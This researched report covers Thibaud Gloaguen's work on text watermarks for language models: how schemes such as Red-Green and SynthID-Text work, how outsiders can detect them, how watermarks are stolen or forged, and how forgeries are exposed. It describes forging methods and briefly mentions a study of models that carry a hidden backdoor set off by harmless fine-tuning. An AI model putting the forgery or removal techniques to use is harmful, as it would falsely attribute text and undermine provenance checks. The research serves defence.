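# Thibaud Gloaguen's research on detecting, forging and embedding watermarks in AI-generated text

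## Gloaguen's work and how text watermarks operate

Thibaud Gloaguen is a doctoral researcher at ETH Zurich who studies text watermarks. A text watermark is a statistical signal hidden in a language model's choice of words. Readers do not notice it, but a detector with the private key, a secret number, can find it. According to an ETH Zurich profile page, Gloaguen studied applied mathematics at École Polytechnique, took a master's in statistics at ETH, and in May 2025 began a doctorate under Martin Vechev in the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab. Gloaguen's main co-authors are Vechev, Robin Staab and Nikola Jovanović.

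Gloaguen began writing papers on watermarks before starting the doctorate. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024), by all four, presents statistical tests that let an outsider tell whether a model carries a watermark. Other researchers used one of these tests in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (ICML 2025) deals with forged watermarks, and *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, a workshop paper from the same year, deals with models whose weights anyone can download. Later work covers fingerprints, which let an owner recognise a model from its replies, and diffusion models, which don't have to write from left to right. In *AutoMark* (2026), Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev use AI agents to invent new watermarks.

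Gloaguen's colleagues Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, a paper readers may credit to Gloaguen, that an attacker can learn enough of a watermark's rules from a model's replies to forge or remove the mark. Gloaguen's own work mostly involves testing for watermarks, exposing forgeries and building new schemes. Gloaguen's main attack paper is not about watermarking. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) built models that behave well until a user trains them further on harmless data, which triggers hidden bad behaviour.

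### Sampling and the Red-Green scheme

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "grey" and "overcast" are likely continuations, "sugary" is unlikely, and a random number determines which word comes next. A watermark alters this random draw.

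Machine-written text can also be traced without a watermark. A provider could store everything its model writes and search that archive, but this would mean storing users' conversations. A classifier could instead look for the style of machine prose. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, point out that such classifiers do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often, and depend on a gap between human and machine writing that may shrink as models improve. A watermark doesn't depend on this gap because the provider deliberately adds a detectable difference to the text.

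Most of the later literature starts from the Red-Green watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. In its simplest variant, the software takes the last token of the text so far (the context), converts it to a number by a fixed scrambling rule, and multiplies that number by the private key. The product seeds a pseudorandom generator, which makes a share γ (gamma) of the vocabulary green and the rest red. The software then adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token and samples as usual. The context changes with each new token, so the split changes too. A second variant uses the last three tokens and the candidate token itself.

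The scheme leaves its mark only where the model has a real choice of next token. The literature calls the amount of choice entropy. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50% and only "grey" is green. With δ = 2, the usual formula for turning logits into probabilities raises "grey" to 88%. But a red token that starts at 99.9% stays above 99% even if every rival is green. Anthropic's example of a step with no choice is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where the only right next word is "Mathematica". Factual passages and computer code have many such steps, so their watermarks are weaker.

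To check a text, the detector needs the text and the key. It does not need the model. At every position it recomputes the green list from the context and looks up whether the token that actually follows is on it. Someone who wrote without the key lands on green with probability γ each time, so the number of green tokens follows a binomial distribution, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) sets out. For a text of T tokens the detector computes

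z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The term γT is the average count expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. So z measures how many standard deviations the text's count is above that average.

With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A text with 90 green tokens has z ≈ 6.5, well above the usual threshold of 4, which 75 green tokens would be enough to pass. If z followed a normal curve, about one unmarked text in 30,000 would reach 4. The watermark is much harder to detect in shorter texts. A 50-token passage with the same 45% share of green tokens has z ≈ 3.3, so the detector does not flag it.

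The normal curve only approximates the binomial, and it understates the false positive rate, the share of unmarked texts that the test wrongly flags. In the example just given, the exact chance of 75 or more green tokens is about 6 in 100,000, but the normal curve gives 2 in 100,000. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the same problem at 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, where the z-test's real false positive rate was consistently higher than the theoretical one. Repetition increases the error, because a phrase that occurs five times is counted as evidence five times. The formula also treats each token's colour as a separate coin toss, although the original scheme fixes the size of the green list exactly. Simulations in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) show that this simplification makes almost no difference once the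 vocabulary is large compared with the text.

### Distortion-free schemes

The Red-Green scheme changes how often the model picks each word, even when averaged over randomly chosen keys. Suppose that at one step "grey" has a probability of 90% and "overcast" 10%, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. With a quarter of the keys, only "grey" is green, and its probability rises to 98.5%. With another quarter, only "overcast" is green, and the probability of "grey" falls to 55%. With the remaining half, both words have the same colour and their probabilities stay the same. Averaged over all keys, the probability of "grey" is about 83%, down from the original 90%.

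A distortion-free watermark leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev write this condition as E[f(U, p)] = p, where p is the model's original distribution, U is the set of pseudorandom numbers derived from the key and the context, f is the rule that combines p and U into a new distribution, and E is the average over U.

SynthID-Text, developed by Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind, meets this condition by choosing each token through a small tournament. In a one-round tournament, the software draws two candidates from the model's own distribution. A function seeded by the key and the context scores every token in the vocabulary 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score becomes the next token, and a random draw breaks ties.

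The same two words show why this works. If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" 0, "grey" loses only when both draws are "overcast", so its probability is 99%. If the scores are reversed, "grey" wins only when both draws are "grey", which happens 81% of the time. If the scores are equal, its probability stays at 90%. The first two cases each occur for a quarter of keys and the third for half, so the average is exactly 90%.

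The full scheme adds rounds, each with its own scoring function. With three rounds, eight candidates are compared in pairs until one is left. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds and a context of four tokens in their experiments. Their basic detector averages the scores across all of a text's tokens and all rounds. The average is near one half for text written without the key and higher for watermarked text. An older scheme in the same family, based on a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, assigns each token a pseudorandom number u between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the largest u^(1/p), where p is that token's probability. This method, the Gumbel-max trick, also averages out to the original distribution.

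The property holds when averaged over all possible keys, but a provider does not draw a fresh key for every reply. With a fixed key, the same context always produces the same scores, so replies to the same prompt lean the same way and vary less. Dathathri and colleagues distinguish several strengths of the property. The weakest covers one token at a time. Stronger versions cover a whole reply or a series of replies, but make the watermark somewhat harder to detect and take more computing time. Dathathri's team chose the version that protects a single reply and accepted some loss of variety between replies. The evidence for individual replies is good, as a live experiment with nearly 20 million Gemini responses found no loss of quality in users' ratings.

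### What a watermark should do

Researchers usually measure detectability by fixing the false positive rate, at 1% for example, and reporting the true positive rate, which is the share of watermarked texts that the detector catches. Quality means that the watermarked model writes as well as the original. In Red-Green schemes, a larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect but lowers the quality of the text.

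A watermark is robust if it survives edits such as deleted words, synonyms, translation and paraphrase. Robustness depends partly on the length of the context. If the scores at each position depend on the four preceding tokens, replacing one token spoils its own score and those of the next four. A shorter context makes the watermark more robust, but it produces fewer distinct green lists, which an attacker can learn more easily.

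The remaining two properties concern adversaries. A watermark is undetectable when nobody without the key can tell that the model has one, however many prompts they send. This is a stronger requirement than being invisible to a reader. Anthropic's assurance that readers cannot distinguish marked from unmarked text may be true even if a customer can find the pattern with a few thousand queries. Several designers of distortion-free schemes have claimed that their watermarks are undetectable, reasoning that a watermark that does not change the distribution gives an outsider nothing to find. Gloaguen and colleagues tested that reasoning.

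Resistance to spoofing means that nobody without the key can produce text that the detector accepts as watermarked. If a scheme lacks this resistance, an attacker can write something vile and have the detector attribute it to a company's model. Jovanović and colleagues argue that an attacker who has learned a watermark's rules can both spoof and remove it, contrary to some researchers' earlier view that a watermark that is easy to spoof is at least hard to remove.

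### Who marks text, and what the law requires

Google was early to put a text watermark into a mass-market product. In May 2024, Google DeepMind announced SynthID watermarking for text in the Gemini app and on its website. It is less clear whether the watermark also appears in text from the Gemini API, which other companies' software uses to access Gemini. In a post on Google's forum titled *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a developer reported finding no definitive statement.

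Anthropic followed in August 2026, when it announced that future Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text worldwide. It has since extended the mark to older models. Its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, with a warning that six of the older ones may not carry the mark reliably when a customer changes the sampling settings. The detector is in private preview, open to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some others. A positive result shows only that Claude probably processed the text at some point, not whether it wrote, translated or heavily edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, by contrast, focused its watermarking mainly on images and audio.

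Anthropic cites European law as its reason. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The rule also applies to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists the exceptions, including source code, very short sequences of characters, and standard editing such as spelling correction. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

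The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems new to the market from that day. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, gave systems already on sale until 2 December 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, the law firm Lewis Silkin reported that day. The duty now applies to both old and new systems.

The Act requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but does not prescribe a technique. These requirements overlap with the researchers' own list but leave out undetectability. A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, adds detail, and signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. By 18 November the European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section on providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the code requires a watermark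 in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, the length of the worked example above. It normally requires two layers of marking, but one is enough for plain text, which has no file metadata to hold a second. Providers must also offer a detector, in principle free of charge, and make it interoperable with other providers' detectors by 2 February 2027, so that people don't have to check a text with each company's tool separately.

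## Testing from outside whether a model is watermarked

Hu and colleagues, who proposed two distortion-free schemes, wrote that it would be "impossible for users to discern" whether a model is watermarked. Gloaguen and colleagues tested such claims by looking for the traces that a fixed key leaves. Their paper, *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, was posted in May 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

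Gloaguen's team assumes the tester has only black-box access, meaning they can write prompts and read replies but cannot see probabilities or set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Earlier work by Tang and colleagues needed either the model's full scores or an unwatermarked copy of the same model, and customers of a commercial model usually have neither. Gloaguen's team wrote a separate test for each of three families of watermark. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the model had no such watermark.

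### Red-Green: a bias that follows the context

In a Red-Green scheme, the green list depends on the context but not on earlier text. The tester therefore asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. "I bought" is the prefix, and the digits fill the whole context. The tester first tries several word lists until the model's choices vary enough for a watermark to shift them, then collects 100 valid replies for each of the 90 combinations of ten prefixes and nine digits.

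For the most frequently chosen fruit, say peaches, the tester computes the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), in every cell of the 10 × 9 table. The paper models this value as

log-odds = x/T + δ′(context) + noise

Here x is the model's own preference for peaches, T is the temperature and δ′ is the shift caused by the watermark. The shift is about +δ/T when peaches is the only green fruit, about −δ/T when peaches is red and another fruit is green, and zero otherwise. If an unmarked model picks peaches 40% of the time, then with δ = 2 and T = 1, a context that makes only peaches green raises this to 83%, and one that makes only peaches red lowers it to 8%. The same shift appears with all ten prefixes.

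A model may also be more likely to output "peaches" after "I ate" for reasons unrelated to watermarking, so the test subtracts each prefix's median. It then flags cells more than 1.96 standard deviations too low or too high. For each context, it counts the low and high flags separately and keeps the larger count. The test statistic is the largest of these counts minus the smallest, so it equals 10 if one context has flags in every row and another has none. To see how often chance would produce such a value, the test shuffles the 90 cells 10,000 times and recomputes the statistic each time. Shuffling scatters flags that a watermark has lined up by context, but makes little difference to flags from random noise, which are already scattered.

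If the test finds a watermark, the tester can estimate δ from the same replies. Finding the context length takes about 5,000 more queries. The tester puts a different digit in front of the run of digits and lengthens the run until the extra digit stops affecting the answers.

### Fixed-Sampling: a limited supply of replies

Fixed-Sampling schemes, which Kuditipudi and colleagues introduced, draw tokens using a fixed list of k random numbers, called the key, without changing the model's probabilities. For each reply, the software starts at a random place in the list and uses the numbers in order. The same prompt and starting place always produce the same reply, so a prompt can have at most k different replies.

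After n queries, the chance that a particular reply has not yet appeared is (1 − 1/k)^n. The expected number of distinct replies is therefore

R(n) = k(1 − (1 − 1/k)^n)

A thousand queries yield about 251 distinct replies when k = 256 and about 791 when k = 2,048. An unmarked model should give 1,000 if the prompt is open-ended enough and the replies are long enough. Gloaguen and colleagues used the prompt "This is the story of" and 50-token replies. They found that chance repeats become exponentially rarer as replies get longer, and that slightly more than 200 tokens would eliminate them even at a temperature of 0.4.

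A Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one set of numbers tends to be larger than another, compares the running count of distinct replies with the straight line expected from an unmarked model. The median p-values were 10⁻⁶⁰ or smaller for k = 256, and between about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 0.004 for k = 2,048. A fall from 1,000 distinct replies to 251 is obvious without a test, but the smallest p-values are less precise than they look, because the test assumes independent observations and successive points on a running count are not independent.

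### Cache-Augmented: marked and unmarked answers from one model

When a context repeats, a fixed key produces the same pseudorandom numbers again, which distorts the text as a whole. Cache-Augmented schemes avoid this by storing the contexts already used and sampling the next token without the watermark when one of them recurs.

This lets a tester sample the model both with and without its watermark. The prompt tells the model to copy out a random string and then choose one of two fruits. The first query puts the relevant context in the cache, so the next 75 answers come from the model's original distribution. The tester then asks another 75 times, with the cache emptied before each query. If the model originally picks each fruit half the time, DiPmark, one of the schemes tested, moves a fruit's share to 20% or 80%, depending on the key, when its strength setting α is 0.3. Fisher's exact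 test then gives the probability that two samples from the same distribution would differ at least this much.

The cache is the weak point, because the designers of these schemes did not say how a real service would run one. The tester has to wait for the cache to clear if all users share it, but can switch accounts if each user has their own. The experiments on open models assumed an empty cache. Some providers might leave the cache out, but the Red-Green test reliably detected the same schemes without a cache on three models.

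### Results on open models

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the tests on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They covered eleven scenarios, including two without a watermark, and four more Red-Green settings in an appendix. Based on the median of repeated runs, no test gave a false alarm on an unmarked model or on one with a watermark from another family. The Red-Green test had a median p-value of 0.02 or less in 54 of 56 combinations of model and setting. It missed the watermark in the other two, both on Qwen2-7B, with medians of 0.117 and 0.179.

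Individual runs were less reliable than the medians suggest. On Llama 2 13B, the cache test had a median p-value of 0.018 for DiPmark at α = 0.3, but it detected the watermark in only 56% of runs at the 5% level and 12% at the 1% level. In one setting without a cache scheme, it gave false alarms in 14% of runs instead of the expected 5%. Some of the rates for Yi1.5-9B must be misprints, because the paper reports detection in every run at the 1% level and in none at the more lenient 5% level.

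At OpenAI's GPT-4o prices of November 2024, running the test cost about $2.43 for Red-Green schemes, $0.28 for Fixed-Sampling and $0.10 for Cache-Augmented. Simple attempts to evade the tests mostly failed. Switching the watermark off for every second query left nearly all the results significant. Switching it off at random for 5% of tokens hid a Fixed-Sampling watermark with k = 2,048, but not one with k = 256.

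The most relevant result for today's products is in an appendix, which shows that SynthID-Text, the scheme behind the watermarks in Gemini and Claude, can be detected from outside even though it is distortion-free. To a tester it behaves like a Red-Green scheme, since a given context always favours the same words. On Gemma-7B, the Red-Green test gave a median p-value of 0.000 to three decimals over 100 runs. The test needed one adjustment because SynthID-Text skips the watermark when a context repeats within a reply. The run of digits must therefore be exactly as long as the context. With five 3s and a four-token context, the last four digits repeat the four that began one place earlier, so the watermark is missing where the tester looks for it.

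### Tests of commercial models

The team also tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro through the companies' APIs in 2024. The lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135, so no test found a watermark. The companies had not said that these models carried one. The results could not rule out a watermark, because a weak one or one from an unknown family would have produced the same results. For the cache test, the team also had to assume that any cache would clear after 1,000 seconds. A later test of Gemini 1.5 Flash found no watermark either, which was consistent with Google DeepMind's statement that it watermarked text in the Gemini app and website. The team did not test the website, which would have required entering thousands of prompts by hand.

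A more informative case is Claude Fable 5.1, released in August 2026, which Anthropic lists as watermarked. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Felix Desyatirikov of ITMO University in St Petersburg ran the Red-Green test on it in ten configurations in September and found no watermark in any of them.

The test may have failed because it puts its digits in the prompt and the model copies them. The public code for SynthID-Text checks for repeated contexts only in the reply, so it treats the copied digits as new. Desyatirikov changed this code on a small open model so that contexts already in the prompt counted as repeats. The test's p-value rose from 0.0005 to 1.0, although the watermark was still active elsewhere. Anthropic has not disclosed how its version handles the prompt.

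Desyatirikov then redesigned the test, giving the model a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asking for it without spaces, so that the context first appeared in the reply. Only the last digit varied. On Fable, the share of the most common word differed by up to 57 percentage points between digits. The largest difference was 7 points on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which Anthropic marked at the time. But a safety filter blocked 44% of the requests to Fable, and blocked requests with some digits more often than others. This made the result inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance.

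By November Anthropic listed Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 as watermarked, and Desyatirikov repeated the test. The difference on Sonnet 5 had risen from 12 points to 47, without any refusals, and the pattern across digits closely matched Fable's. Haiku 4.5 had hardly changed. A large difference proves little by itself, because Qwen3-8B, an unmarked open model, reached 59 points in the same test. The change in Sonnet 5 is better evidence, because a natural preference for certain digits would not appear within two months in an otherwise unchanged model. Claude's watermark is therefore probably detectable from outside, but the published test did not find it, and few testers will have results from before a model was marked.

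### Can a watermark stay hidden?

The three tests have no guaranteed power, which is the chance of detecting a watermark that is present, and more queries do not always help. When Desyatirikov reduced SynthID-Text to a single tournament round, the Red-Green test detected it in only 13% of trials, even with 1,000 replies per cell. With two rounds, ten replies per cell were enough to detect it in every trial. The tests also cover only watermark families that the authors knew about.

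At the same conference, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024) presented Water-Probe, a single method intended to work on all schemes, in *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?*. The prompt makes the model write a few arbitrary words before it answers a question, such as one asking it to name a country with a large population. Those words determine, or at least reveal, which pseudorandom numbers the watermark uses for the answer. The tester measures how the answers change from one opening to another, then does the same with a second, similar question. In a watermarked model, the two sets of changes resemble each other. Across eight watermarks and nine models, the average similarities were 0.25 to 0.81 with the version that works on every scheme, compared with 0.03 for unmarked models. That version needed about 10,000 replies, while a simpler one for context-based schemes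 needed about 1,000.

Liu and colleagues also proposed a defence called Water-Bag. The provider picks a key at random for each reply from a set in which every key has an inverse, so the biases cancel out over many replies. With eight keys, the similarity in one version of the test fell from 0.32 to 0.07. Water-Bag should also defeat Gloaguen's Red-Green test, which averages many replies. Ordinary key rotation does not defeat the Red-Green test, which still gave median p-values below 0.0001 with three unrelated keys. But Water-Bag makes the watermark less robust. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the provider's detector had an F1 score, which combines missed texts and false alarms, of 0.70, compared with 0.84 with one key.

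A scheme by Christ and colleagues goes further, with a mathematical proof that it is undetectable. The software writes without a watermark until the text contains enough entropy, then uses that unpredictable passage to seed the mark. All the tests described here depend on recreating the same conditions many times, which a tester cannot do when the seed is a long random passage that will practically never recur. The scheme has had little practical testing, and current evaluations suggest that it generates text slowly.

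Gloaguen and colleagues built a simpler hybrid that applies Aaronson's Gumbel-max watermark only when the preceding few tokens were surprising enough. Raising the threshold for surprise weakened the evidence available to an outsider faster than the evidence available to the provider's detector. A threshold may therefore exist that makes the watermark hard for outsiders to find but still detectable by the provider. They did not measure how well the hybrid survives editing, and they expect some trade-off between secrecy and strength.

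The authors acknowledged that their tests could help people avoid watermarked models or prepare attacks such as spoofing. They published the tests because they thought it was more important for providers and legal authorities to know how easily outsiders can detect most watermarking schemes.

### The cost in variety

The Fixed-Sampling test works because the watermark makes a model repeat itself. This repetition also matters to users who never look for a watermark. Gloaguen, Staab and the same two colleagues explain why it happens in *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, a February 2026 preprint that treats watermarking as an optimisation problem. The key and the context give every token a score, such as 1 for green and 0 for red. The watermark should make high-scoring tokens as likely as possible without changing the model's distribution by more than a set amount.

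The result depends on where that limit applies. A hard constraint limits the change under every set of scores. If the limit uses KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the best solution multiplies the probability of each green token by e^δ and rescales, which is exactly the Red-Green scheme. A soft constraint limits only the average change over all sets of scores. If the average must not change at all and the scores follow a Gumbel distribution, the best solution is the Gumbel-max watermark.

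If "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50% at some step, a soft constraint allows a scheme that always picks "grey" for half of the possible keys and always picks "overcast" for the other half. Each word's average probability across keys is still 50%, and the detector gets the strongest possible signal. But the provider uses only one key, so the same context always leads to the same word, and anyone who sends the same prompt again gets the same text. The paper proves that with continuous scores, the optimal watermark under a soft constraint alone is always deterministic in this way.

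To measure how watermarks affect variety, the team had Llama 3.1 8B write 100 replies of 200 tokens to each of 100 questions. They compared the replies using Self-BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as texts share more short word sequences. They adjusted each watermark so that its detector identified 95% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate. At this setting, the schemes that preserved quality best tended to be the most repetitive. Gumbel-max and a new soft-constraint scheme had the best quality but very low variety, while hard-constraint schemes kept more variety but lowered quality. The team measured quality by perplexity, which is low when another model can predict the text well. This could favour bland text, but the new scheme also gave the best balance of quality and detectability when the team measured quality by accuracy on coding and maths problems.

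Standard evaluations can miss this loss because they often collect only one reply per prompt. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta (2026) call determinism the one important drawback of Gumbel-max and add a second key. By default, the software uses the second key for a random 10% of tokens, so that repeated prompts lead to different replies. Raising the share towards 50% increases variety but weakens the signal. In their tests, TextSeal was easier to detect than SynthID-Text at the same level of variety. The second key would probably not hide the watermark from outsiders, since the Red-Green test could still detect a scheme that rotated three keys.

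## Exposing forged watermarks and limiting false alarms

A watermark detector can attribute text to the wrong source either by accepting a forged watermark or by raising a false alarm, which means finding a watermark in text that has none. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) developed a test for forgeries in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, which they first posted in October 2024 as *Discovering Clues of Spoofed LM Watermarks*. Two years later, Gloaguen and colleagues addressed false alarms in *AutoMark*.

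### The trace that forgers leave

The most practical way to forge a watermark is learning-based spoofing. A forger collects text from the watermarked model, learns to imitate the watermark's pattern, and then uses another model to write new text with that pattern. Further forgeries cost almost nothing and can cover subjects that the original model would refuse to write about. Some watermarks also encode a customer number, which lets a forger frame a particular customer.

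Gloaguen's team studied two methods of forging watermarks. Stealing comes from an earlier paper by Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*. The forger estimates which tokens are green by comparing how often they follow a given context in watermarked and ordinary text. In Distillation, by Gu and colleagues, the forger trains another model on watermarked text until that model's output carries the watermark.

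Both methods learn from a limited sample. The forger reliably picks green tokens after word sequences common in the sample, but has to guess after unfamiliar ones. Suppose γ is 0.25 and half of a 200-token forgery consists of familiar sequences. If the forger picks green tokens 80% of the time there and 25% of the time elsewhere, the text has 105 green tokens and a z-score of about 9. The ordinary detector cannot distinguish it from a genuine text of the same length with 105 green tokens, which has the same score. However, the forgery's green tokens cluster in word sequences common in the forger's sample, while the colours in the genuine text do not depend on that sample.

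The test measures this clustering as a correlation. The provider uses the private key to work out the colour of every token, with 1 for green and 0 for red. The forger's sample is unknown, so the provider instead counts how often each token occurs together with its context, in any order, in a public collection of web text. The statistic S is the rank correlation between the colours and these counts. Using ranks prevents a few very common phrases from dominating the result. The choice of collection matters little. Even a set of maths texts gave usable results for Stealing, although the forged texts continued news articles.

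Genuine text has some correlation too, because the watermark has little effect on predictable words. For example, "America" after "United States of" is green no more often than by chance, and the phrase is very common. So common sequences in genuine output tend to be green slightly less often than rare ones. The size of this effect varies from text to text.

The provider therefore needs a baseline. It gives the first 25 tokens of the suspicious text to its own watermarked model as a prompt and has the model write a continuation of the same length. This continuation is certainly genuine and covers a similar subject. If S is the correlation in the suspicious text, S′ the correlation in the new one, and n the number of tokens in each, the test computes

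Z = (S − S′) / √(2/n)

with a small adjustment for the use of ranks. For a genuine text, Z roughly follows a standard normal curve, so a value far from zero points to forgery. The team also tried a fixed baseline computed from 512,000 tokens of genuine text, but it led to too many false accusations.

With three-token contexts, the provider can skip the new continuation. It looks up how common the context's earliest token is on its own, instead of counting whole sequences. In genuine text, that frequency is almost unrelated to the colour, so the expected correlation is zero. The shortcut saves computing time but catches fewer forgeries.

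### How much text the test needs

In the main experiments, Llama 2 7B carried a Red-Green watermark with γ = 0.25 and contexts of one, two or three tokens. The Stealing forger used Mistral 7B and 30,000 watermarked texts. The Distillation forger used Pythia 1.4B and 640,000 shorter texts. It could not reliably forge the watermark with three-token contexts, so the team left out that combination. They joined passages of 50 to 400 tokens into longer texts and kept only those that the ordinary detector accepted as watermarked. The table gives the share of forgeries that the test caught when set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine texts as forged.

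| Forging method | Context length | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | 1 | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Stealing | 2 | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| Stealing | 3 | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Stealing, test without a new continuation | 3 | 27% | 55% | 88% | 97% |
| Distillation | 1 | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Distillation | 2 | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

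The rows for three-token contexts are not directly comparable with the others because the team doubled δ to 4 for those rows to make Stealing succeed more often.

The trace seems to come from gaps in the forger's knowledge, since the forger's choice of model made little difference, even when it was the same model as the provider's. When the forger collected nine times as much text, the share of 1,000-token Distillation forgeries the test caught fell only from 94% to 87%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Mixing up to 20% human writing into genuine text, or paraphrasing it by machine, did not lead to more false accusations.

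The test also works on the Gumbel-max watermark, using each token's pseudorandom score instead of its colour. It detected 90% of Distillation forgeries at only 500 tokens, but wrongly flagged about 2% of genuine texts, instead of 1%. The team did not try it on SynthID-Text.

A single short text usually provides too little evidence to expose a forgery. The denominator √(2/n) is 0.063 at 500 tokens and 0.026 at 3,000, so the same difference in correlation gives a test statistic about two and a half times as large in the longer text. At 200 tokens, the length above which the EU code of practice requires a watermark, the test caught 3% to 25% of forgeries in an experiment with different prompts. It caught 45% to 59% when the watermarked model was Mistral 7B. A text of this length may therefore be a forgery even if the test finds nothing.

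A positive result can also mislead if forgeries are rare. If a provider checked 1,000 disputed texts of 500 tokens each and ten were forgeries, the test would catch about five of them, at a detection rate of 47%. It would also wrongly flag about ten genuine texts.

The provider can get more evidence by pooling texts from one source, such as a single account. The first 25 tokens of each text serve as the prompt, so the provider needs about 17 texts of 200 tokens each to get 3,000 usable tokens. Pooling weakens the signal if the account posts both genuine and forged texts.

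### Forgeries outside the test's reach

The test is not guaranteed to detect forgeries. Gloaguen and colleagues expect that forgers who choose their queries adaptively, to fill the gaps in their knowledge of the watermark, may avoid leaving the trace. The test also assumes that the key is secret, because a forger with a leaked key has no such gaps. It does not work for schemes that use one green list for every context, because a forger can learn that list completely.

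Other kinds of spoofing do not involve learning the watermark. In piggyback spoofing, someone changes a few words of a genuine watermarked text to alter its meaning. In an example from *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), an accolade becomes a harsh critique, and the detector still gives a confidence score of 0.85. Most of the tokens still come from the watermarked model, so the forger's trace is missing. A forger can also query the watermarked model at every step of writing, but this is expensive.

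Forgers have since become better at passing detectors. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the EACL conference in March 2026, trains a model on watermarked text and then amplifies what the model has learned. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the detector accepted 70% to 99% of the forged Red-Green texts as watermarked. It also accepted more than 80% of the SynthID-Text forgeries on one set of prompts, but only 6% to 13% on another set, which asked for book reports. That was about the same rate as for unmarked text.

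These results do not show whether the forensic test would catch DITTO, because An and colleagues did not run it. DITTO learns from a finite sample, as Stealing and Distillation do, and gives more weight to word sequences that appear often in it. This should produce the correlation that the test detects, but An and colleagues did not measure it. In *RLSpoofer*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) likewise judge forgeries mainly by whether they pass the detector and keep the original meaning.

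De-Mark may come closer to an adaptive forger, because it sends the model targeted queries to learn which tokens the watermark favours. In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the ordinary detector accepted 98% to 100% of De-Mark's forgeries, though only 47% to 64% met the study's combined standard for acceptance and text quality. These acceptance rates don't show whether targeted queries also remove the trace.

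### False alarms that depend on the key

In the DITTO experiments, at thresholds that should have flagged 1% of unmarked texts, the detectors flagged 6% to 15% of replies from models without a watermark. Rough approximations and repeated phrases can both cause such false alarms. In *AutoMark*, Gloaguen and colleagues examine another cause, the choice of key.

Most published schemes aim for what the paper calls soundness over the key, which requires that, for any unmarked text, a randomly drawn key has at most an α chance of giving a p-value of α or less. But a provider draws one key and keeps using it, so people whose writing goes through the detector need to know how often that particular key raises false alarms.

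The paper explains the difference with a deliberately bad detector. The key divides the vocabulary at random into 100 classes, and the detector flags a text if its last token belongs to the first class. For any given text, this happens with about one key in 100, so the detector is sound over the key. But if the key puts the full stop in the first class, the detector flags most human texts.

Soundness given a key is a stricter condition. It requires that, for any fixed body of unmarked text and any threshold α, at most a share β of keys have a false positive rate above α. With β = 5%, a provider has at least a 95% chance of drawing a key whose false positive rate on that text is at most α. The condition does not limit the false positive rates of the remaining keys.

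A detector that is sound over the key can meet the stricter condition by multiplying every p-value by 1/β. With β = 5% and α = 1%, a text then needs an original p-value of 0.05% or less to count as watermarked. Averaged over all keys, at most 0.05% of unmarked texts reach that level. If more than 5% of keys had a false positive rate above 1%, the average would exceed 0.05%, which is impossible.

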